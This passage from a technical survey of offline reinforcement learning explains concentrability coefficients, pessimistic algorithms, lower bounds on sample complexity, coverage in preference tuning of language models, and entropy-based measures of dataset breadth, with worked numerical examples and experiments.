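| 99.9% | 0.01 bits | 1.01 | 1,009 | 990 |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 | infinite | 1,000 |

The most random behaviour therefore gives by far the worst coverage of the path that matters. This is consistent with the earlier count of unseen actions, because that count compared behaviour policies at equal numbers of visits to a state, and here the visits are very unequal. In 1,000 episodes, the uniform policy reaches the last step about twice. The 90% policy reaches it about 387 times and takes the wrong action there about 39 times, so it covers even the wrong actions better at that step. Any general argument for maximum-entropy data must therefore concern the spread over state-action pairs, since maximum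 spread within each state fails here.

The C_all column gives the coefficient under the stricter standard. The hardest pair to cover is now the wrong action at the last step, which requires nine right actions and then an error. If the behaviour policy is right with probability *p* at every step, the coefficient is 1/(*p*⁹(1 − *p*)) for any *p* of at least one half, and it is smallest at *p* = 0.9. Behaviour that is usually right therefore gives the best coverage even when every bad policy must be covered, although a perfect expert does not meet the standard.

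The example is deliberately a hard case for random behaviour. If a wrong action had no lasting effect, uniform behaviour would reach every step and its C\* would be 2 instead of 1024, while the 90% policy's would be 1.1. How much random behaviour raises C\* depends on how hard it is to recover from a mistake.

### How coverage enters an error bound

Training makes the error small on average over the log, but the return of a policy depends on the error in the places the policy visits. The coefficient converts one average into the other. If a policy's visits ν(*s*,*a*) never exceed C times the log's frequency d^D(*s*,*a*), then for any error *e*

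$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[e(s,a)^2\big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[e(s,a)^2\big]$$

The root-mean-square error along the policy's path is thus at most √C times the one on the log.

Chen and Jiang use this step to analyse fitted Q-iteration, a batch version of Q-learning. In each round, it computes bootstrapped targets for the whole log and fits a new Q-function to them by regression. It picks this function from a fixed class F, such as all the functions that a particular network can represent. After enough rounds, and with probability 1 − δ, the learned policy's return is within a fraction ε of the largest possible return from the optimum, provided the number of transitions *n* is of the order

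$$n \;\sim\; \frac{C_{\text{all}}\,\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

The amount of data the bound requires is proportional to C_all. In the ten-step task, switching from the 90% policy to the uniform one raises C_all from 26 to 1024, so the bound requires about 40 times as much data.

The theorem also assumes completeness, which means that the Bellman backup of any function in F is also in F. Without completeness, the regression target in some round may be one that no function in F can match. Enlarging F can break completeness, because a new function's backup may lie outside the enlarged class. Realisability is a weaker condition that requires only that F contain the optimal Q-function, so enlarging F always preserves it.

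Jia and colleagues explain why some dependence on the coefficient is unavoidable. They compare two environments that differ only in the reward at one rarely logged state, which is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The policy under evaluation visits this state often enough for the difference to matter, but a learner cannot tell the environments apart until the state appears in the log, which takes at least C samples on average. In the uniform log of the ten-step task, the rewarded action appears once in 1,024 episodes.

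### Why pessimism needs less coverage

The bound for fitted Q-iteration uses C_all because nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will output. A standard decomposition makes the problem visible. Let *f* be the learned Q-function, 𝒯*f* its Bellman backup under the true environment, and π_f the policy that picks the action with the highest *f*. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[\mathcal{T}f - f\big] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}\big[f - \mathcal{T}f\big]\Big)$$

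where J is expected return. The first term contains underestimates along the optimal policy's path, and the second contains overestimates along the learned policy's path. That second path may lead anywhere, because overestimates attract the policy. Controlling the second term by coverage alone would require data everywhere.

Pessimism can also keep the second term from being positive, by lowering the algorithm's estimates enough that *f* never exceeds its own backup. Only the first term then remains, so the log needs to cover only the optimal policy's path. But lowering the estimates makes the underestimates in the first term larger, so the algorithm must make only small reductions where data is plentiful.

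Rashidinejad and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, starting with the simplest case, a single state with several arms. Even in this case, picking the arm with the highest average reward in the log is unsafe. Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log contains only one pull of the second arm, there is a 25% chance that its average is 1 and it is wrongly chosen. They prove that problems of this kind exist for any log of at least 500 samples, even when the best arm makes up more than 90% of the log, and that the expected loss stays constant however large the log gets.

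Their remedy is to choose the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the average reward minus a penalty:

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

Here |A| is the number of arms, N(*a*) is the number of times *a* appears in the log, and δ is the accepted probability that some bound fails. With two arms and δ = 0.001, if the best arm has 1,000 pulls averaging 0.5, its penalty is 0.06 and its bound is 0.44. The arm with one lucky pull has a penalty of 2.04 and a bound of −1.04, so the algorithm does not choose it.

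The proof takes a few lines. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average lies within its penalty of the true mean *r*(*a*). Let â be the chosen arm and *a*\* the best one. Then

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a^*)-b(a^*)\;\ge\;r(a^*)-2b(a^*)$$

The first step holds because the bound for â is valid, the second because the algorithm chose the highest bound, and the third because the average for *a*\* is at most one penalty too low. The loss is therefore at most 2*b*(*a*\*), which depends only on how often the log contains the best arm. The best arm appears about N/C\* times in N samples, so the loss is of order √(C\*/N).

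For tasks with many steps, the algorithm subtracts a penalty in every backup. This penalty shrinks with the square root of the count N(*s*,*a*). When the penalties exceed the statistical errors everywhere, the estimates stay below their backups, and the remaining loss is about twice the penalty averaged over the optimal policy's visits. Apart from logarithms and the horizon, that average is

$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,d^D(s,a)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}}\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{N}}$$

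for S states and an optimal policy that picks one action in each. With the horizon included, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a bound of the order √(S C\*/((1 − γ)⁵N)). They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}+\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}$$

The two results agree on how the loss shrinks with N when C\* is clearly above 1, but differ on how it depends on the horizon. When C\* is almost exactly 1, the loss falls as 1/N, the known rate for cloning an expert. In the ten-step task, the bound requires about 357 times as much data from the uniform policy as from the 90% policy.

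The same argument works for any policy that the log covers, not just the optimal one. Suppose the best way past the mug is on the right, but the log contains only passes on the left. C\* is then infinite, yet the algorithm still does nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers. Ordinary Q-learning has no such guarantee, because it may choose an unlogged route that hits the mug.

The theorem relies on exact counts in a finite table. Such counts are impossible with continuous states, so practical methods such as CQL have to compute their penalties from a learned function. The C\* bound does not automatically apply to them.

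### What good coverage cannot buy

In some environments, no dataset of reasonable size has good coverage of every policy. Chen and Jiang prove this with a branching tree in which each sequence of actions leads to its own leaf. With two actions and ten steps there are 1,024 leaves, so any data distribution puts probability at most 1/1024 on some leaf, and C_all is at least 1024. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one where the probability is slightly higher. Even a learner that could choose its data freely would have to test the leaves more or less one by one. By contrast, a well-chosen behaviour policy could cover the ten-step lock because the lock has only ten states before the episode ends.

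C_all can be much smaller in some large environments. Suppose a program sees camera images of a grid with 36 cells and has four actions. The number of possible images may be enormous, but Chen and Jiang show that some data distribution always achieves a C_all of 144, the number of cells times the number of actions.

Even with good coverage, a learner must generalise across states that it has seen once or never. Chen and Jiang conjectured that coverage and realisability together are not enough to do this efficiently, meaning with an amount of data that does not depend on the number of states and grows only polynomially with the horizon, the coverage coefficient, the accuracy and the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

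*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies a learner that knows *d* numerical features of every state-action pair, where the Q-function of every policy is a weighted sum of these features. The log covers every direction in feature space equally. If the task had one step, ordinary regression would need only a modest amount of data. The paper proves that with H steps, estimating the value of a given policy to within a constant error can take on the order of (*d*/2)^H samples, which is ten billion for 20 features and ten steps.

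In this construction, each step has *d*/2 ordinary states that appear in the log and one special state that never does. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states, scaled so that its value is √(*d*/2) times theirs. A small error in the ordinary states' values therefore becomes a larger error in the special state's value. One of the two actions leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state, so the error grows by a factor of √(*d*/2) with each step back. With 20 features, the error is 100,000 times its original size after ten steps.

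This result concerns feature coverage. The special states are missing from the log, so the concentrability coefficient for the evaluated policy is infinite, and the conjecture remained open. The result is still a practical warning about logs that look diverse when one measures diversity in a network's features.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) settled the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. They assume two actions, a C_all of at most 16, and only two candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct for every policy at once. Even then, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. With fewer samples, the algorithm loses a constant fraction of the achievable return in some environment that meets these assumptions.

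The construction involves one choice between two actions. The first leads to a known reward of 3/8 per step. The second leads to a random state from a hidden "planted" subset of a large pool, and from there to either a reward of 1 per step or no reward. States outside the subset behave differently and no policy can reach them, but the log contains all states in the pool in equal proportions.

In one version of the environment, half the pool is planted, and a planted state leads to the reward with probability 1/4. In the other, a quarter of the pool is planted, and the probability is 1/2. In both versions, 1/8 of the logged transitions from the pool lead to the reward, and the constants also make every other outcome as frequent in one version as in the other. But the second action is worth 1/4 per step in the first version and 1/2 in the second, so the right decision differs. The learner could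 identify a planted state that appeared both as a destination of the second action and as the start of another logged transition, but such repeats are rare in a very large pool.

Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage, since the log includes unreachable states that obscure how the reachable ones behave. Adding data can therefore make the decision harder when the learner can't tell which data is relevant. This is a worst-case result in an artificial environment, so it doesn't show that broad robot or game data has this effect.

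One objection is that real logs contain only states that somebody reached. To address this, Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem for data from a mixture of policies. In this setting, the number of samples must grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the horizon. Jia and colleagues still considered the data unnatural, because the learner saw only the first two steps of each episode.

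They therefore studied how to estimate a given policy's value from complete trajectories collected by a single behaviour policy. The data required can still grow exponentially with the horizon H, even when the concentrability coefficient grows only polynomially and the small function class contains the correct Q-function. An aggregated concentrability coefficient governs the difficulty. It measures coverage after merging all states to which every candidate function gives identical values. In their example, the ordinary coefficient is of order H³, while the aggregated one is exponential in H. The result concerns policy evaluation, so it does not by itself show how hard it is to find a good policy from such trajectories.

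### Partial coverage and the optimal Q-function

These results did not settle a case close to how people use CQL, where the log covers only the optimal policy and the algorithm approximates the optimal Q-function directly. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that realisability, completeness and a small C\* are not enough in this case, even together.

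In their counterexample, an episode begins with a choice between two actions. The better one gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads through a large group of intermediate states to a safe final state. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads through a second large group to a risky final state. In the safe state, an action *z* gives a reward of 1. In the risky state, *z* gives 0, one of the other two actions gives 1, and the other gives −2. The log contains both opening actions equally often but only *z* at the end. The optimal policy takes the better opening action and then *z*, so C\* is at most 2.

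With optimal play, every intermediate state in both groups is worth exactly 1, so the optimal Q-function there doesn't reveal which final state comes next. Even with only four candidate Q-functions, the learner may be unable to identify which opening action leads to the safe state. If it picks the wrong one, it reaches the risky state, where the log can't be used to tell which of the untried actions is good. Choosing the opening action at random and then playing *z* loses slightly more than 1/2 on average.

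The exact result is that bringing the expected loss down to ε takes at least the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\Big\{\sqrt{S},\;\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

transitions, where S is the number of states. In simpler problems, failing to distinguish two actions whose values differ by Δ costs only Δ. Here it costs about 1/2 even if Δ is 0.01, and with enough states it takes on the order of 10,000 samples to avoid that loss. Complete trajectories do not solve the problem, although the bound then also depends on the horizon.

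Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating values and choosing a safe policy are separate difficulties. They illustrate the second with two ways of being pessimistic. Suppose the data leaves two possibilities for a pair of actions. In the first, *x* is worth 1 and *y* is worth 0. In the second, *x* is worth 0.49 and *y* is worth 0.51. One approach is to assume the second possibility, because its optimal value is lower, and play *y*. This loses 1 if the first possibility is true. The other approach is to play *x*, the action with the best worst case, which never loses more than 0.02. Many methods that approximate the optimal Q-function use the first approach, because that function does not directly give the value of other policies.

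Positive results need further structure, such as a sufficiently large gap between the best and second-best action in every state, or regularisation, which adds a penalty to the objective for moving away from a reference policy. For the regularised problem with completeness, Liu and colleagues obtain a loss of order √(C\*/*n*), omitting factors for the horizon, the size of the function classes and the strength of the penalty. They also give the first such guarantee for CQL beyond the tabular case. This lends some theoretical support to methods that stay close to a reference policy, though the guarantee is relative to the best policy under the penalised objective.

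The table below condenses their overview of known results. "Strict coverage" means that the probability of moving to a state, from any state and action, is at most C times that state's share of the log. A "no" means that a counterexample exists, though learning may still succeed in some such problems.

| Coverage | Assumptions about the function class | Further assumption | Efficient learning guaranteed? |
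|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | contains Q\* | none | yes |
| All policies | contains Q^π for every policy | none | no |
| All policies | contains Q\* and is complete | none | yes |
| Optimal policy only | contains Q^π for every policy and is complete | none | yes |
| Optimal policy only | contains Q\* and is complete | none | no |
| Optimal policy only | contains Q\* and is complete | value gap or regularisation | yes |

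### Coverage in preference tuning

The same distinction between full and partial coverage appears when developers tune language models on a fixed set of human preferences. The prompt is the state, a complete response is the action, and the log consists of pairs of responses with a label for the preferred one. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the logged pairs alone, with online reinforcement learning from human feedback. The online method fits a reward model to the pairs, then samples new responses from the language model and optimises their predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The paper proves that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy may give any response more than C times the probability that the reference model gives it. Taken literally,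 this makes C at least as large as the number of possible responses, or about 10^470 for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The online method needs such a bound only for policies within a limited distance of the reference model. The penalty keeps the model within that distance because the drift is measured on the model's own samples, whereas DPO can shift probability to responses that the log never contains. The paper's hybrid method, HyPO, adds a drift penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples to DPO. HyPO outperformed DPO on a summarisation task and on general chat benchmarks, so at least some of the benefit of online training does not require new human labels.

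### Why the coefficients are hard to use in practice

Computing C\* requires knowing where the optimal policy goes, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Computing C_all requires knowing where every possible policy goes, which depends on how the environment behaves in states that the log may not contain. The denominator can also be hard to estimate from the log. With 1,000 episodes of uniform behaviour in the ten-step task, there is a 38% chance that the log contains no completed run. One cannot tell from such a log whether the coefficient is 1024 or infinite.

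A maximum is also a crude summary, because a single missing pair makes the coefficient infinite even if the optimal policy visits it only once in a million steps. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their condition can exempt a set of pairs that the optimal policy rarely visits if the possible loss there is added to the bound. Other definitions replace the maximum with an average, and differential concentrability compares the mismatch between policy and data across states. All of these still depend on a target policy's visits, which are unknown.

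Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of performance guarantees, recommends estimating substitutes for coverage and holding back a learned policy when they look poor. These substitutes include an estimated density ratio between the policy's visits and the data, and the leverage score, which measures how unusual a state-action pair's features are compared with those in the log. Such checks can catch obvious gaps, but leverage scores measure feature coverage, which Wang, Foster and Kakade proved insufficient. In their construction, the special states have the same leverage score as the ordinary ones, so states that never appear in the log would appear as well covered as the most frequent ones.

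## Entropy and how it differs from coverage

Entropy depends only on the log, so one can estimate it without specifying a target policy, unlike a concentrability coefficient. It often works as a substitute for coverage, because a log that spreads its transitions evenly over many state-action pairs should leave few gaps. However, it can fail badly, and it matters which entropy one measures.

### Three kinds of entropy

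To get one figure for a whole log, one averages the action entropy over states, weighted by how often each state occurs. Occupancy entropy, the spread over all state-action pairs, is

$$H(d^D) = -\sum_{s,a} d^D(s,a)\log d^D(s,a)$$

It splits into the entropy of the state frequencies and the average action entropy:

$$H\big(d^D(s,a)\big) = H\big(d^D(s)\big) + \sum_s d^D(s)\,H\big(\beta(\cdot|s)\big)$$

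A log can have high occupancy entropy because it contains many states, varied actions in each state, or both. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* starts from a third quantity, transition entropy, which also includes the reward and the next state. The probability of a complete transition is d^D(*s*,*a*) times the environment's probability *p*(*r*,*s′*|*s*,*a*). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

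$$H(s,a,r,s') = \sum_{s,a} d^D(s,a)\,H\big(p(r,s'|s,a)\big) + H(d^D)$$

The first term is environment noise and the second is occupancy entropy. Suppose one log contains four deterministic moves equally often, and another contains a single move with four equally likely outcomes. Both have a transition entropy of 2 bits, but the second log contains nothing about the other three moves. *A Dataset Perspective* still counts the noise as exploration, because repeating unpredictable moves yields more information about the environment. In a deterministic environment the first term is zero, so transition entropy equals occupancy entropy.

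### Entropy without coverage, and coverage without entropy

Suppose a grid has 64 cells and five actions (four directions and staying put), which makes 320 state-action pairs. Each log in the table below has 50,000 transitions, and the entropies are in bits.

| Invented log | State entropy | Average action entropy | Occupancy entropy | Pairs present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves in a closed room of 4 cells | 2 | 2.32 | 4.32 | 6% |
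| Fixed route through all 64 cells | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20% |
| One move repeated, every other pair once | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 100% |
| All pairs equally often | 6 | 2.32 | 8.32 | 100% |

The agent in the closed room has the highest possible action entropy but never visits the other 60 cells. The log of one repeated move has entropy close to zero, yet it contains every state-action pair. Some of those pairs are rare, so its coverage is complete only in the sense that none is missing. If a policy spends 10% of its time at one of the rare pairs, that share is 5,000 times the pair's share of the log.

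How much state coverage random actions give depends on the environment. MountainCar, a standard control task, resembles the closed room. A weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and reaching the upper slopes takes long runs of the same action, which random choices rarely produce. In 100,000 transitions, the random datasets of *A Dataset Perspective* contained about 3,300 distinct state-action pairs on average, slightly fewer than the 3,400 in its expert datasets. A noisy expert produced about 14,100. In a small grid world with lava, by contrast, random behaviour produced about 1,900 distinct pairs and the expert only 112. Job scheduling suits random behaviour especially well because, as *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* points out, every schedule takes the same number of steps whoever makes the choices.

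Even occupancy entropy hardly registers a missing pair. If a log is spread evenly over 319 of the 320 pairs, its entropy is 8.317 bits instead of 8.322, but the concentrability coefficient is infinite for any policy that needs the missing pair. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) therefore proposes a different measure for collecting data:

$$H_\alpha(d) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^\alpha$$

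This becomes the ordinary (Shannon) entropy as α approaches 1 and the logarithm of the number of pairs present as α approaches 0. Values in between give rare pairs more weight than Shannon entropy does. For the log of one repeated move, the entropy is 0.11 bits at α = 1, 2.55 at α = 0.5 and 8.32 at α = 0. The paper proves that, when α is small, maximising this entropy bounds the number of samples needed for later planning. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise reports that Shannon entropy penalises small probabilities far less aggressively, and *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another entropy as an objective for collecting data.

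### The minimax argument for uniform data

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of data distribution on Q-learning with function approximation*, give a game-theoretic reason to prefer high entropy. Let ν be the state-action distribution that the log will have to serve. They measure the mismatch by an averaged kind of concentrability coefficient, which in squared form is

$$L(\nu) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\nu(s,a)^2}{d^D(s,a)}$$

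L is the ratio ν/d^D averaged over the visits in ν. One player chooses the data distribution d^D to make L small. An adversary then sees that choice and picks the ν that makes L largest.

Because ν(*s*,*a*) is at most 1, its square is at most ν(*s*,*a*), so L cannot exceed the largest value of 1/d^D(*s*,*a*). The adversary can reach that limit by putting all of ν on the rarest pair. The first player therefore minimizes the limit by making the rarest pair as common as possible. With N pairs, that pair's share can be at most 1/N, and only the uniform distribution achieves this. The uniform distribution also has the maximum entropy.

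In the grid with 320 pairs, the worst case is 320 for uniform data and 50,000 for the log of one repeated move. The argument also holds for the largest ratio, the form of the coefficient used in the previous section.

The proof, however, ranks distributions by the share of their rarest pair. In a task with four pairs, a log with shares of one third, one third, one third and zero has an entropy of 1.58 bits and an infinite worst case. A log with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has only 1.36 bits, but its worst case is 10. The proof favours maximum entropy but does not show that more entropy is always better below the maximum. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021), includes a simulation with randomly drawn distributions. The distributions with higher entropy produced datasets with better coverage at every dataset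 size, and on average they were closer to the other distributions. Higher entropy therefore tends to go with better coverage, but not in every case.

### Real policies are not arbitrary

The adversary in this game can choose any distribution, even one concentrated on a single state-action pair. Most policies cannot produce such a distribution, because the environment determines where each action leads. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead considers only the distributions that policies can produce. It defines coverability as the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could have for those policies. Coverability never exceeds the number of state-action pairs and can be much smaller.

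*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as equivalent to cumulative reachability. For one time step, this is the sum

$$\sum_{s,a}\max_\pi d^\pi(s,a)$$

in which each pair contributes the highest probability with which any policy can reach it. To achieve a coefficient equal to this sum, give every pair a share of the data proportional to its contribution. No distribution can do better. If no ratio exceeds C, then each pair's contribution is at most C times its share of the data, and adding up over all pairs shows that the whole sum is at most C.

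Suppose there are ten state-action pairs at some step. The maximum probability with which any policy can reach a pair is 1 for two of them and 0.05 for the other eight. These maximums sum to 2 + 8 × 0.05 = 2.4, which is the best coefficient any data can achieve. The data that achieves it gives the two easy pairs about 42% each and the others about 2% each. Uniform data has the maximum entropy, 3.32 bits against 1.98, but its coefficient is 10, about four times worse. If only one target policy matters, data from that policy does better than both, with a coefficient of 1.

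Santos and colleagues also tested the premise by computing the best data distribution for two environments with known transition probabilities. Their algorithm alternates between finding the policies for which the current distribution is worst and adjusting the distribution to suit those policies better. The first environment was a grid in which an action sometimes sends the agent to an arbitrary cell. With a discount γ near 1, the best distribution was close to uniform, because the agent can get from any cell to any other. With a lower discount, the best distribution was concentrated near the starting corner, although every cell kept a share of at least 0.67%.

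In the second environment, the agent follows one of several parallel paths and cannot turn back. The best distribution there had less than maximum entropy even at γ = 0.99. Santos and colleagues conclude that uniform data is a good choice when nothing is known about the environment, but that better choices exist when some knowledge of it is available.

Uniform data may also be impossible to collect. In the ten-step task of the previous section, uniform data would require half of all visits to the first state to end the episode there, so the last state could never be visited as often as the first. Santos and colleagues suggest looking for the policy whose state distribution is closest to uniform. If closeness is measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, this is the policy with the highest state entropy.

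### A four-state example

The arguments so far treat each state-action pair separately. A network shares its parameters between pairs, so the proportions of pairs in the data can matter even when every pair is present. Santos and colleagues built a small task to show this. In state 1, action A gives a reward of 100, then ends the episode with 99% probability and leads to state 2 otherwise. Action B gives −10 and always leads to state 2. In state 2, A gives −35, B gives 30, and both end the episode. Without discounting, the true values are 100.3 for A and 20 for B in state 1, and −35 for A and 30 for B in state 2. The best choices are therefore A in state 1 and B in state 2.

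The learner has only three weights for these four values. B has its own weight in each state, but A has one weight for both, so its estimated value in state 2 must be 1.25 times its estimated value in state 1. The true values of A are 100.3 in state 1 and −35 in state 2. No weight fits both, and the fitted weight is a compromise that depends on how often A occurs in each state in the data. The learner chooses correctly in both states only if its estimate for A in state 1 is above 20, the value of B in that state, and below 24, because 1.25 × 24 = 30 is the value of B in state 2.

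The table below follows from their update equations with bootstrapped targets. The data in every row includes all four pairs, and the first column gives the split between the two linked pairs.

| A in state 1 : A in state 2 | State 1: A, B | State 2: A, B | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 : 60 | 10.4, 20 | 13.0, 30 | state 2 only |
| 50 : 50 | 22.1, 20 | 27.6, 30 | both |
| 60 : 40 | 34.9, 33.6 | 43.6, 30 | state 1 only |
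| 70 : 30 | 49.0, 51.3 | 61.3, 30 | neither |

The last row shows the effect of bootstrapping. The target for B in state 1 includes the inflated value of A in state 2, so it becomes −10 + 61.3 = 51.3 and exceeds the value of A in state 1. When Santos and colleagues fitted the weights directly to the true values, B in state 1 kept its correct value of 20, and the learner made only one mistake.

A random policy takes B in state 1 about half the time, so it reaches state 2 in about half the episodes, and the linked pairs occur in a ratio of roughly two to one instead of the balanced split. In a version of the task with a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.25, data from a fully random policy therefore led to one wrong choice, while uniform data led to none.

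However, the success of uniform data in this example depends on the constants. If the factor is 1, the formula gives a workable range of about 41% to 48% for A in state 1, and an even split leads to the wrong choice in state 2. The task shows that proportions matter when features are shared, but not that equal proportions are generally right.

### Experiments with DQN and CQL

Santos and colleagues then trained two methods offline, DQN (which does nothing about unseen actions) and CQL (which lowers their estimated values). They used six environments. Two were grids of 64 cells, one with walls, and a third had five parallel paths on which a wrong action led to a dead end without reward. The other three were the classic control tasks pendulum, MountainCar and CartPole.

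They generated the data with behaviour policies derived from the optimal Q-function. Some policies took the optimal action except for a fraction ε of the time, when they chose at random. Others, called Boltzmann policies, ranged from strongly preferring the best actions to strongly preferring the worst. The environments were almost deterministic and the networks were large enough to represent the optimal Q-function, so neither noisy outcomes nor a lack of capacity should explain the failures.

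Datasets with higher occupancy entropy tended to give higher returns in all six environments, for both methods, though some low-entropy datasets also did well. The comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy, because low entropy can come from either near-optimal or reliably bad behaviour. Averaging over both probably makes low entropy look worse than it is for expert data.

Santos and colleagues tested coverage more cleanly by taking the same datasets and making sure that every state-action pair appeared at least once. This improved DQN in every environment. Without the added pairs, DQN had done poorly on data from optimal or nearly optimal policies, improved as ε rose, and in some environments got worse again when behaviour became very random. CQL already learned well from nearly optimal data, and the added pairs helped it little there.

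DQN did not need full coverage, though. It still earned the maximum return in the open grid when the data covered 87% of the pairs. In MountainCar, it reached 97% of the maximum return with data that covered 68% of the pairs, and 94% with uniform data that covered them all.

Full coverage was not sufficient either. Returns were lower the further a dataset's distribution was from that of the nearest optimal policy, even when the dataset contained every state-action pair. These full-coverage datasets contained everything there was to learn about the environment, but the methods still failed to learn it. DQN did better than CQL on datasets far from the optimal distribution. CQL's penalty treats a good action that appears once much like an unseen one, so it can suppress the information that the added pairs supplied.

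They hypothesise that some distributions obstruct the spread of Q-values. Bootstrapping carries the value of a goal backwards step by step, and a rarely sampled state-action pair on the way becomes a bottleneck. High entropy would then help partly by reducing such bottlenecks. They suggest that sampling some transitions more often than others might solve the problem.

The training settings make the hypothesis plausible. In the open grid, the goal is 14 moves from the start. The log has 50,000 transitions and each training batch has 100, so a state-action pair that appears once in the log is sampled about once every 500 batches. The target network is refreshed every 1,000 steps, so the pair is sampled about twice between refreshes. If most of the 14 moves are that rare, the value estimate for each gets only a couple of small updates before the next refresh, while thousands of updates for common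 pairs push the shared weights in other directions. Fujimoto and colleagues listed this training mismatch as a cause of extrapolation error.

Santos and colleagues conclude from this result that a bounded concentrability coefficient may not be enough for offline learning. That conclusion is too strong if "bounded" only means finite. Adding one sample of each pair makes the coefficient finite, but it may still be as large as 50,000, and the error bounds in the previous section grow with its square root. Theoretical guarantees of good results apply when the coefficient is small, and these datasets do not test that case.

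### Measuring breadth in practice

The simplest measure counts distinct state-action pairs. *A Dataset Perspective* divides the count by that of a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment, and calls the result SACo, for state-action coverage:

$$\text{SACo}(D) = \frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here *u* is the number of distinct pairs, and the reference is the replay dataset. In one MountainCar run, random data scores 3,315/13,740 = 0.24 and noisy expert data scores 1.07. The score can exceed 1 because replay data is not always the most varied. For very large logs, *A Dataset Perspective* uses HyperLogLog, a method that estimates the number of distinct items, typically to within 2%, without storing them.

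The paper motivates SACo as a stand-in for occupancy entropy because the entropy estimated from a dataset's frequencies can never exceed log *u*(D), where *u*(D) is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset. When data is scarce, this estimate is too low. With a million equally likely pairs, the true entropy is 19.9 bits, but 100,000 transitions cannot give an estimate above 16.6. Using log *u*(D) instead can reduce the bias. With plentiful data, however, log *u*(D) can be far too high. For the dataset dominated by one repeated move, it gives 8.32 bits instead of 0.11. SACo therefore measures how many distinct pairs are present, regardless of how often each appears, and the sort of dataset on which Santos and colleagues saw both methods fail gets a full score.

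An entropy-based score has the opposite weakness, since it can be high for a dataset that covers few states. When *A Dataset Perspective* replaced SACo with estimated entropy, most datasets scored near 1, and random data scored much higher than it had with SACo. This is because a random policy spreads its visits fairly evenly over the few states it can reach.

Continuous states must be divided into bins before state-action pairs can be counted, and the count depends on the bin size. Counts from different studies are therefore comparable only if the bins match. For example, Santos and colleagues used 50 bins for each of MountainCar's two state dimensions. With three actions, this makes 7,500 possible pairs, only about half the number that *A Dataset Perspective* counted in its noisy MountainCar data.

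Finer bins soon become useless as the number of dimensions grows. *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2020) compares several measures on artificial data with 25 dimensions, where cutting each dimension in half already produces 33.5 million bins. Data centred on the middle of the space scatters over these bins in the same way whether it is tightly packed or widely spread, so counting bins cannot distinguish the two.

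Two other measures in their comparison avoid bins. One takes the average side length of the smallest box that encloses the data, which a few extreme points can maximise. The other adds up the variances of all dimensions, which gives too much weight to the most distant points. On a scale from 0 to 1, uniform data has a variance of 0.083, while data with half its points at each end has a variance of 0.25, so two narrow clusters score three times as high as full coverage. Hollenstein and colleagues found that neither measure detected the large empty region between two clusters, which makes both particularly unsuitable for multi-modal logs.

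Their own proposal measures how far the data is from uniform, using relative entropy in both directions. This requires an estimate of the data's density, which one can get from nearest neighbours. If R is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among *n* points in *d* dimensions, the estimated density is

$$\hat q = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,R^d}$$

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A short distance means a dense region. In 25 dimensions, however, "near" loses much of its meaning. With 100,000 evenly spread points, a cube that contains one point on average extends over 63% of every dimension. Near the edge of the space, part of the ball lies outside the region where data can be, which distorts the estimate.

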